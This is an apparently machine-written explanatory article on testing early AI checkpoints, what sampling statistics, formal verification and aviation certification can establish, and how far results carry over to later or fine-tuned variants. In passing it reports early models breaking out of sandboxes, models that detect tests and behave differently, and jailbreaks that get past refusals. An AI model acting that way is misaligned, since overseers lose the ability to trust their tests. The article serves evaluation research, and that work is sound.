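# Testing an early model checkpoint before deployment, and whether its safety carries over to later versions

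## What is a model checkpoint, and what can change after it is tested?

A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a saved copy of an AI model at one point in its training. Developers of large language models, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, save many checkpoints of each model. Before a release, the developers and outside evaluators test one or a few of these checkpoints for safety. They check, for example, whether the model will help someone build a weapon, leak private data or break out of the computer environment it works in. People often end up using a different version from the one tested. The developer may train the tested checkpoint further, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, connect it to new tools or put new filters around it. Customers may retrain it on their own documents, and the developer may later build a larger model by the same method.

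Testing before deployment therefore leaves open what a limited number of tests can establish about a checkpoint that will be used in millions of untested situations, and how far the findings apply to a version that differs from it.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of data, mostly text for a language model, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal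 of knowledge but makes a poor assistant because it mostly continues whatever text it receives.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples of the answers it should give. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

The public sees little of this process for most commercial models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) is an exception, documenting a family of six open models. The largest, with about 375 billion weights, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and then trained on another 1.9 trillion, chosen more carefully, in a stage many developers now call mid-training. The team then used reinforcement learning to make five specialist copies, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction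 following. It merged their weights into one model and finished with a round of supervised fine-tuning. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a series of phases, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the weights that the earlier phases produced. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved to disk at some point in training. Developers choose how often to save one. The Allen Institute for AI saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 training steps and published 267 of them for a single model, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), while the K2 Team published 380 across its six models. A model is finished when its developer decides to stop training it, since no technical event marks a checkpoint as final.

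### A family tree

The following family is simplified, but it contains the relationships that matter for testing.

```
training recipe
├── base model
│   └── early post-training snapshot
│       └── release candidate
│           └── released version
│               ├── compressed copy
│               └── customer's fine-tune
└── larger model (same recipe, its own weights)
```

The early post-training snapshot is saved partway through the training that turns the model into an assistant. Developers sometimes use such snapshots for real work. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company gave its own staff access to an early version on February 24, six weeks before it published the card. Some of the troubling behaviour reported in the card comes from early versions.

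A release candidate is a checkpoint that the developer may deploy as it stands. The released version is that checkpoint plus everything the developer adds around it, such as standing instructions, filters, tools and a chat window. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT. Two products can use the same weights. According to Anthropic's joint system card, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follow the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when a filter in Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model supplies the reply. A user can therefore receive replies from different checkpoints in the same conversation.

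Outside testers may also have tested a different version from the one released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation organisation METR examined an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

Two other versions are made from the released model, a compressed copy and a customer's fine-tune. The developer makes a compressed copy by storing each weight in fewer bits, a process called quantisation. Quantisation shrinks the K2 Team's largest model from 706 to 214 gibibytes by rounding 97% of its weights. A customer makes a fine-tune by training the released model further on a smaller set of data they choose, which can weaken safe behaviour that the developer built in.

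The larger model is related to the smaller one but was not made from it. Four of the K2 models, with 3.7 to 36 billion weights, share the same recipe and the same 22 trillion pretraining tokens, but each has its own weights. Testers can apply what they learn about the smallest model to the others only by arguing that models made in the same way behave similarly.

Real model families are more complicated than the diagram. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three separate lines of models that the Allen Institute trained from the base model OLMo 3 7B: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that went straight to reinforcement learning. The K2 flagship has five parent models because the team merged five specialists. A single table of results can also mix scores from different checkpoints. For two of the smaller K2 models, some of the published benchmark scores come from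 later checkpoints, which the team had trained a little more to prevent repetitive loops.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard

A safety test can examine a model's capabilities, propensities, or safeguards. A capability is something a model can do when someone makes it try, such as finding an unknown flaw in a web browser and writing a program that exploits it. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a model given a routine job in a restricted environment might stay inside it or look for a way out that nobody asked for. A safeguard is a protection around or inside the model, such as a filter that detects and blocks requests for attack code.

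Capabilities and propensities need different statistical models. In the usual model of a capability, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with ability. A propensity, however, can be too strong or too weak. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on a model in which each test item has a lower and an upper bound, and it places the AI on a scale from −3 to +3 for traits such as risk aversion. Another of these traits is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. An AI with sound medical knowledge can still do harm if it has that habit. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes the general point that some failures come from a tendency that distorts the AI's decisions, and that more ability would not fix them.

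A change to the model can affect one of the three without affecting the others. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have different safeguards but the same weights, and therefore the same underlying capability. A round of post-training may make a model more likely to go along with users without adding to its knowledge of chemistry. A larger model may refuse dangerous requests just as often as a smaller model in the same family, but be far more useful to someone who gets past the refusal.

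Developers already judge what a model can do separately from whether it is safe to release. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, and released it with protections that its *Safety overview* describes as significantly strengthened. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also directs providers to consider sources of risk other than capabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists propensities and affordances among them. An affordance is something the model's surroundings allow it to do, so giving the model a new tool adds affordances without changing its weights.

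These categories overlap somewhat. Developers would call a trained refusal a safeguard, while testers would call it a propensity. It is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so further training can accidentally damage it, which can't happen to a separate filter.

### Helpful-only versions

If a tester asks for help with a pathogen and the model refuses, the tester learns something about the model's safeguards but almost nothing about its capabilities. Developers therefore also make a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. In section 1.1.4 of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic describes this version and the snapshots it takes at various points in training. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on.

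Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that testers need both versions. Tests without safeguards approximate the harm that someone could do after stealing the weights, or after finding a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusals. Tests with safeguards measure how well the protections work. The two results combine in four ways:

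| | Reliably refuses | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even as downloadable weights | May be safe to release now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe behind a controlled interface, with the weights kept secret | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

The top right cell matters most for later versions. A model there is safe because it is incompetent, so a variant loses that safety as soon as it becomes competent.

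When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 5 for influence campaigns, it used the helpful-only version to test whether the model could run such a campaign and the fully trained version to test whether the model would refuse.

Bowen and colleagues point out that a model may have no helpful-only version from before its safety training, because developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. The developer then has to build a helpful-only version specially, and the released model does not descend from it. For Mythos 5.1, refusals lowered the scores on several tests of help with biological weapons, so Anthropic took some of the published scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Even that snapshot occasionally refused, though Anthropic judged the effect on its conclusions to be insignificant. The substitution is sensible, but it means that part of what Anthropic reports about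 the released model's capability is inferred from a different checkpoint.

### What "certify" could mean

Here, certifying a system means deciding, on stated evidence, that people may use it within stated limits. That decision could rest on very different claims.

The weakest safety claim is that testers looked for failures and found none. It covers only past testing, so no later accident can prove it false, and it gives little assurance about the future. The claim is more informative if the testers also report how long they looked, what access they had and how hard they tried.

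A second kind of claim is that the model is above or below a threshold. Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots during training, then makes its final decision based on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. This decision is a judgement, without an error rate. The company found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and applied the protections as if it did.

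The strongest of these claims is that the failure rate is below a stated number under stated conditions. The failure rate is the probability that one use, drawn from a stated mix of uses, ends in a defined failure. For example, a certifier might claim that "when customers write to this assistant through the bank's website, it discloses another person's data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations." Someone could show that claim to be wrong. To make it, the certifier also has to specify what counts as a failure, which conversations count, and which version of the assistant the claim covers.

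Any of these can contribute to a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. Because a safety case is specific to a context, one written for the release candidate does not automatically cover the same weights with access to a company's payment system.

### From the tests to the checkpoint, and from the checkpoint to its variants

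A variant is any later or altered version of a tested checkpoint, or another member of its family. Justifying the strongest kind of certificate for a variant takes two steps. Let *p* be the failure rate of the tested checkpoint and *q* that of the variant under the same conditions.

The first inference is from a sample of tests to *p*. We cannot observe *p* directly, but if the tests resemble real use, we can calculate an upper confidence bound *u*, the highest failure rate that the results do not rule out at a chosen level of confidence. More tests without a failure lower *u*.

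The second inference is from *p* to *q*. More tests of the original checkpoint don't help with it, because a developer who knew *p* exactly could still be wrong about *q*. The developer also needs to know how the change affects the failure rate. For example, if a certain kind of compression raises the failure rate by at most *d*, then *q* is at most *u* + *d*. The tests give *u*, but *d* has to come from experience with similar changes or from an understanding of what the change does to the model.

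Suppose a software company tests a release candidate on 3,000 messages that try to extract someone else's account details, drawn at random from the kinds of attempts that banks see. The model refuses every time. If its failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, 3,000 refusals in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, so the company certifies a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the true rate is 1 in 5,000, the certificate is correct.

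A bank buys the model and fine-tunes it on 2,000 transcripts from its telephone desk. In each, the clerk reads out the balance as soon as the caller asks, because the identity check took place before the transcript begins. The fine-tuned copy learns to answer as the clerks do, but without the check, and it now complies with 1 in 20 such messages. The certificate is still correct about the release candidate, but the bank's customers use the fine-tuned copy. If the bank had tested its own copy on the same 3,000 messages, it would have seen about 150 disclosures.

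## How does testing a learned model differ from inspecting manufactured parts?

The software company that tested its release candidate on 3,000 messages relied on arithmetic that factories have used for about a century. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample from a batch of goods, called a lot, and the buyer accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out an economical method for a buyer who receives separate lots from a producer. According to NIST, the American standards institute, inspectors usually sample because the test destroys the item, or because testing every item would cost too much or take too long.

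### One lot of bolts

Suppose a factory receives 50,000 bolts. An inspector tests 300 chosen at random and accepts the lot only if none is defective. If 1% of the bolts are defective, each tested bolt has a 0.99 chance of being good, so the lot passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The same calculation gives the chance of passing for lots with other defect rates.

| Share of bolts that are defective | Chance that the lot passes |
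|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

The buyer risks accepting a bad lot (the consumer's risk), and the producer risks having a good one rejected (the producer's risk). ASQ, the American quality engineers' society, traces both concepts to Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories. The rule above puts a high risk on producers, because a lot with only one bad bolt in 1,000 fails 26% of the time.

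The 5% is the chance that a lot with 1% defective parts passes inspection, not the chance that a lot that has passed is that bad. If a producer sends only lots with 1% defective parts, about one in 20 passes, and every lot that passes still has 1% defective parts.

Inspectors need no knowledge of metallurgy for this, but they must draw the sample at random from the lot that the buyer is about to use, and the result alone doesn't extend to next week's delivery. To use evidence from past deliveries, they need a further assumption. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), applies to a series of lots from a single process or supplier. Inspectors may test less, or skip some lots, while the results stay good, and they test more when defects increase. ISO describes the aim as putting pressure on the producer to keep up average quality,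 while limiting the consumer's risk of accepting an occasional poor lot. An isolated lot has no such history. In the 1999 edition, ISO told users in this situation to check how likely their plan was to pass lots of each quality, and referred them to a separate set of plans for isolated lots.

### Approving a design and checking the units

Engineers distinguish type approval, a check of whether a design is sound, from production conformity, a check of whether each unit matches the approved design. An aviation authority approves a new type of aircraft after calculations, ground tests and flight tests on a handful of examples. The manufacturer then has to show that every aircraft it builds conforms to that type. Acceptance sampling of bolts is a conformity check, so it would not reveal that the designer had chosen a bolt that was too thin.

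For a language model, the conformity question is nearly trivial. Copies of the weights are identical, and an operator can confirm this in seconds by comparing checksums, which are short values computed from the files. The software company's 3,000 messages therefore tested the design. The company had only one "unit", the model, and sampled the messages it might receive.

The formula still works with messages in place of bolts, but there is less reason to trust the result. An inspector can sample from the lot itself, whereas next year's messages don't exist yet, so testers have to sample from a stand-in, the test distribution, and hope that it resembles what users will send. Some users will also search for failures, which doesn't happen with bolts, trying one wording after another until the model fails. Once someone knows a message that works, a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 on random messages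 offers little reassurance.

A bad bolt affects only the machine it is in, but a message that extracts account details from one copy of a model will probably work on every copy. Unlike a bolt's diameter, a language model's response can also change from one test to the next, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. It can therefore pass a test once and fail when sent the same message again.

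### Parts, programs and learned models

Conventional software, which people write line by line, falls between the two.

| | Machined part | Conventional software | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Differ slightly | Identical | Identical |
| What testers sample | Units | Inputs | Inputs |
| Source of faults | Design, manufacture, wear | Design | Data and training |
| Standard of correctness | Drawing with tolerances | Written requirements | Partly written, partly a matter of judgement |
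| Basis for claims about untested cases | Physics | Reading or proving the code | Mostly statistics |
| Effect of a small change | Engineers can usually calculate it | Programmers can often trace it | Hard to predict without testing |
| Reaction to a test | None | Only if someone programs one | Possible without anyone programming it |

An inspector can't count defects without a standard of correctness. Two people with the same gauge will agree on whether a bolt is within a tenth of a millimetre of the drawing. But the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) notes, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that the behaviour of learned systems may be difficult to describe fully through requirements. The difficulty is greater for language models. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so any evaluation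 has to substitute a check with a definite yes-or-no answer. Their toxicity tests checked whether another model scored the text at 0.5 or above, which means that the scoring model's mistakes carry over into the count of failures.

Engineers can use physics to predict how a part will behave in cases they didn't test. If a steel beam holds 15 tonnes, it will also hold 12, because the stress in it rises steadily with the load. Safety factors rely on the same regularity. Aircraft structures must carry one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service, and a structure that does so has a margin at every lower load of the same kind.

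Neither habit transfers well to a learned model. An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy whose pixels differ too little for anyone to see. It is worth testing with attacks harsher than those expected in practice, but harshness can't be measured on a single scale, as load can in tonnes. A model that resists an elaborate jailbreak may still answer the same request when it is made in another language.

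Retraining is closer to designing a new part than to making another unit. If a designer moves a hole in a bracket by five millimetres, an engineer can recalculate the stress around it and leave the rest of the analysis alone. Fine-tuning can shift weights throughout a network, and the bank from the earlier example has no comparable way to calculate how training on 2,000 telephone transcripts will change its assistant. EASA similarly says of machine learning in general that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it.

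ISO's reduced inspection depends on a run of good lots from one process. A model developer doesn't usually have such a run for its largest model, because it trains that model only once and has often changed the training recipe by the time it trains the next. By the standard's logic, a new checkpoint is therefore closer to an isolated lot. The factory analogy fits small models better, if the recipe is treated as the production process and each trained model as one unit. A researcher could train 20 small models by the same recipe, changing only the random starting weights, and measure how much their failure rates vary, which would provide evidence about the process.

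The last row of the table is the least familiar from factories, because a part such as a bolt does not react to being inspected. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during emissions tests because programmers had written code to detect the tests. A language model may also detect a test and behave differently, even if nobody intended it to, which makes it harder to compare versions as well.

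### What conventional software adds

A program doesn't wear out. A bug is present in every copy from the first day but causes a failure only when an input triggers it, and two nearly identical inputs can take different paths through the code. Software engineers therefore couldn't rely on steady loads and safety factors, long before machine learning. Testing alone gives them only limited assurance because they can't run enough tests, and the same is true for models.

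They make up for this partly with paperwork. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, by Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes the usual procedure, in which engineers document what the software must do, link its behaviour to those requirements, and show by testing that it meets each one. They also examine what happens when equipment fails or a sensor sends bad data.

Engineers can sometimes go further and prove that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th edition of an annual competition for tools that do this automatically. AI is now reducing the work such proofs take. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that much of this work is writing detailed proofs and finding invariants, statements that remain true each time a loop repeats. Language models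 are good at proposing both, and engineers don't have to trust the proposals because a proof checker rejects any that are wrong.

This progress doesn't automatically extend to language models. A model's weights are billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) therefore judges the older, requirement-driven approach to certification unsuitable for AI-based systems.

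### What formal verification can prove about a network

Proofs about neural networks nevertheless supply some of what physics supplies for a beam. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) contrasts a test, which checks one input, with a proof, which shows that the network's output has a desired property for every input in a specified region. Researchers most often study a property called local robustness. They take a photograph that the network labels correctly, allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount *ε*, and try to prove that no combination of these changes alters the label.

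The verifier can't try all the combinations, so it calculates limits on each layer's output. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *y₁* = *x₁* + *x₂* and *y₂* = *x₁* − *x₂*, and the next adds them to get *z*. A crude method calculates that *y₁* and *y₂* each lie between −2 and 2, treats them as independent, and gets a range of −4 to 4 for *z*. A sharper method keeps the formulas, so *x₂* cancels, leaving *z* = 2*x₁* and the exact range, −2 to 2. If the safety property were "*z* never exceeds 3", the sharper method would prove it, while the crude one would return "unknown".

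Both methods are sound, meaning that they never prove a false property, but neither always reaches an answer. A complete verifier always reaches one if given enough time. When the limits it calculates are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases and recalculates the limits for each, but the number of cases can grow very quickly. Proving robustness is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, and current case-splitting methods take exponentially long in the worst case.

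*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on the field's annual competition, describes 25 sets of problems on networks ranging from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest network is an image classifier, and the properties to be verified concern changes to its input, from a single pixel to all 150,528. Researchers have posed these problems, but the tools can't necessarily solve them all.

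A more typical success is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. An engineer can write a dangerous situation as a range for each input and state what the advice must be. The original researchers needed between seconds and days for each proof, and some runs never finished, whereas the competition allowed 116 seconds.

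Other problems in the competition concern whether a small flight controller keeps a drone stable, and whether a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component behaves sensibly. Collins Aerospace supplied properties for the second network that an engineer would recognise, such as a requirement that inputs within given ranges produce an estimate within an expected range.

Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The competition's image transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion weights, roughly five million times as many. Memory is part of the obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a single layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone.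 When they split the whole calculation across two processors, peak memory fell by half, but on deeper networks the limits became too loose to be of much use. Splitting only the stored weights cut memory use by 34% to 39% without changing the limits.

A network can also pass verification incorrectly because of an error in the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues awarded verifiers 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. They also included a set of problems in which every property is false, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug.

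### Proofs about language

Language models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs, a problem that more memory won't solve. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a property that should hold for every sequence of tokens up to a given length. A verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every sequence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts. Proof becomes practical only when someone can describe the allowed inputs compactly, as a pattern or a logical condition, and most of what people type into a chatbot can't be described that way.

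One way round this is to verify a smaller network. In another set of competition problems, a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies the list. The set includes two such networks, one of which has to recognise when someone is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers reword a sentence in many ways, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and use a verifier to try to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that such verified networks could serve as filters for larger systems. However, the proof covers only the lists inside the box, and a rewording that the researchers didn't include may produce a list outside it.

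*BEAVER* works on full-sized language models and addresses a narrower question, which is how likely a model is to give an acceptable response to one particular prompt. At each step, the tool takes the most probable unfinished response and looks up the model's probabilities for every possible next token. It then sorts finished responses into acceptable and unacceptable. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 70% and the unacceptable ones 15%, the true chance of an acceptable response is between 70% and 85%, whatever the unexplored 15% contains. Further steps narrow this range.

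Wadhwa and colleagues ran the tool on five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, and called a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable response was below 90%. On toxicity, the tool proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a verifier that sampled responses one by one, and used less than a quarter of the computation. The models' risk profiles differed by subject. Qwen3-4B, the safest of the five on toxicity, was risky on 54 of 300 toxicity prompts but on 103 of 300 prompts that invited insecure code.

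These proofs cover models large enough to matter, but only very short responses, up to 16 tokens in the privacy tests and 32 in the others. They also hold only for the verified weights, the chosen prompts and the chosen definition of an unacceptable response. To generalize to other prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 at random from a large collection of adversarial prompts and calculated a confidence interval. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the collection's privacy prompts were risky for every one of the five models. This step uses Dodge and Romig's method again. Verification assesses each prompt far more precisely than an ordinary test would, but the claim about the whole collection still rests on a random sample.

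A later version of a model gets no cover from any of this. Anyone who changes the weights has to run the proof again.

### How aviation handles learned components

EASA has tried to fit learned components into a system of type approval designed for parts and conventional software. Its central idea is learning assurance, the counterpart of the procedures for developing conventional flight software. Since nobody can trace each weight to a requirement, the developer must supply evidence about the data, the training and the finished model.

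Conventional development follows a V shape, going down from requirements to detailed design and back up through testing. For learned models, EASA's work with the company Daedalean describes a W shape, which adds a middle section for preparing data, training the model and verifying what it has learned. The developer then implements the model on its intended hardware and verifies it again. This second check is directly relevant to tested checkpoints and their variants, because the trained model and the version that will fly are verified separately, even though one comes from the other.

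The developer must also define an operational design domain, the conditions under which the component has to work as expected. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this definition guides how developers select, collect and prepare the training data. For a camera that finds the runway, it might specify daylight, a range of approach angles and a minimum visibility. Testers then know which conditions to sample, and the resulting claim applies only to those conditions and not, for example, to fog.

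A set of NASA slides describes EASA's first guidelines as aimed at supervised, off-line learning. The developer trains such a model on labelled examples before it enters service, and its weights stay frozen in flight, so the aircraft carries the same model that was tested. EASA says learned systems may be sensitive to model updates, and the assurance it expects includes configuration control (keeping track of which version is in use). Its lines of enquiry for authorities also cover how operators detect changes in the incoming data after deployment.

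Most of this is still guidance or proposal. EASA published its first proposed specifications in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to respond to public comments on them. The specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA issued draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human user present.

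Language models fit this scheme badly because their appeal is that they aren't limited to a narrow domain. A developer could impose a limit, as in the earlier example of a certificate for messages about bank accounts. The developer would then need a filter to block other messages, or at least flag them, and would have to test that filter too.

### Where models are easier to test than parts

The comparison so far has favoured the bolt, but none of NIST's reasons for sampling applies to a model in quite the same way. Testing doesn't damage a model the way a crash test destroys a car, and testers can run a thousand identical copies at once. Running 32 prompts in parallel, *BEAVER* processed 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, using one graphics processor for most of the models.

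Testers can also return a model to exactly the same state and change one thing. If a customer's message caused a disclosure, they can resend it with one word altered, or without the standing instructions, and see whether the disclosure still happens. An investigator with a snapped bolt can only examine that bolt and test others that differ slightly from it.

Testers who have a model's weights can also measure what happens inside it. *BEAVER* depends on this access to read the exact probability of responses that a tester might wait years to see. Researchers who attack image classifiers use the weights to calculate which small change to a picture will do the most damage. Outside evaluators who can use a model only through a company's interface usually can't do either, and Wadhwa and colleagues say their method doesn't work through such an interface.

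Most tests of a model can be repeated at little cost, which also weakens a common reason for testing one item and relying on the result for another. A carmaker has to judge most of its cars from the few it crashes, because a crash test destroys the car. The bank could run the software company's 3,000 messages on its own fine-tuned copy if the company shared them. Some evaluations remain expensive, especially those that need human experts or let a model work on a task for days. Skipping the others after a model changes saves a developer or customer much less than a carmaker saves by not crashing every car.

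## How much can a finite set of tests show about one fixed checkpoint?

In the banking example, the software company ran 3,000 tests without a failure and certified a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A few lines of algebra connect the two figures and show how little the company could promise about a product that handles 100 million conversations.

### The zero-failure bound

As before, *p* is the checkpoint's failure rate. Suppose that testers draw *n* inputs independently from the conditions that the certificate covers. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound *u* is the failure rate at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

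(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Any failure rate above *u* would make the clean record even less likely. For more than about 30 tests, *u* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that the bound allows in 100 million uses |
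|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (1 in a million) | about 100 |

The company's clean record is therefore compatible with about 100,000 disclosures in 100 million conversations. The true number may be far smaller, or zero, but 3,000 tests can't distinguish these cases. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. To show that the expected number of failures in 100 million conversations is below one, the company would need 300 million clean tests, three times the number of conversations.

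When some tests fail, testers can use an interval that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. For *k* failures in *n* tests, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. If the company had seen 3 disclosures in its 3,000 tests, the observed rate would be 0.1% and the interval would run from about 0.02% to 0.29%. A company that cares only about the upper limit can use 5% instead of 2.5% in calculating it, which lowers it to 0.26%. With no failures, this one-sided limit is the zero-failure bound.

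The arithmetic holds only if the testers chose their plan before seeing any results. Suppose a developer has 20 snapshots, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and runs 3,000 tests on each. Any one snapshot has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. A developer who picks that snapshot and reports its result has mostly selected for luck, and should test it again on fresh inputs. A developer who trains away the failures should also retest on fresh inputs instead of relying on a rerun of the same tests.

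### Where testing alone runs out

Engineers of safety-critical software ran into these limits long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. A computer that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies.

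Extrapolating from the progress of debugging doesn't overcome the limits of testing. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers had removed one bug to 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another possible shortcut is to combine several imperfect components. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote on each output, where each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. The chance of a wrong vote within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but it could be as high as 1% if they tend to fail on the same inputs. In an experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found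 far more shared failures than independence would predict.

AI developers may understate the risk if they multiply the failure rates of two safeguards, because the same message, such as one in a rare language or a home-made code, could easily defeat both. For example, if a model wrongly complies with 1 harmful message in 1,000 and a filter misses 1 harmful output in 1,000, multiplying the two gives a rate of one in a million.

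Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. More generally, after *t₀* failure-free hours, the chance of running for *t* more without a failure is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). If we count conversations instead of hours, 3,000 tests without a disclosure give the banking assistant a chance of about 1 in 33,000 of getting through 100 million more conversations without one.

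An observer who already has good reason to trust the program will reach a better figure, but that trust needs evidence too. A developer might point to a run of earlier products made by the same method. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, the estimated chance that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight safe models in a row, the ninth would have an estimated 90% chance of meeting the same standard, provided the models are alike enough to count as repeats of one experiment. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that software products are usually that similar.

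Self-driving cars are a more recent case. By the rule of three again, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Engineering.com's *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. The figure comes from the research organisation RAND, whose *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that some claims would take hundreds of billions of miles to show and concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

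Part of this problem doesn't apply to language models, because most tests of them are cheap. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) put the cost of 50 answers to each of 225 prompts at 95 cents for a small model, including having a second model judge every answer. At that price, 3 million tests would cost about $250.

When it becomes easy to run many tests, flaws in the testing process matter more. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed this in conventional software in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so confidence depended more on whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method for judging outputs. The reliability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it, and Littlewood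 and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

### Forecasting from near misses

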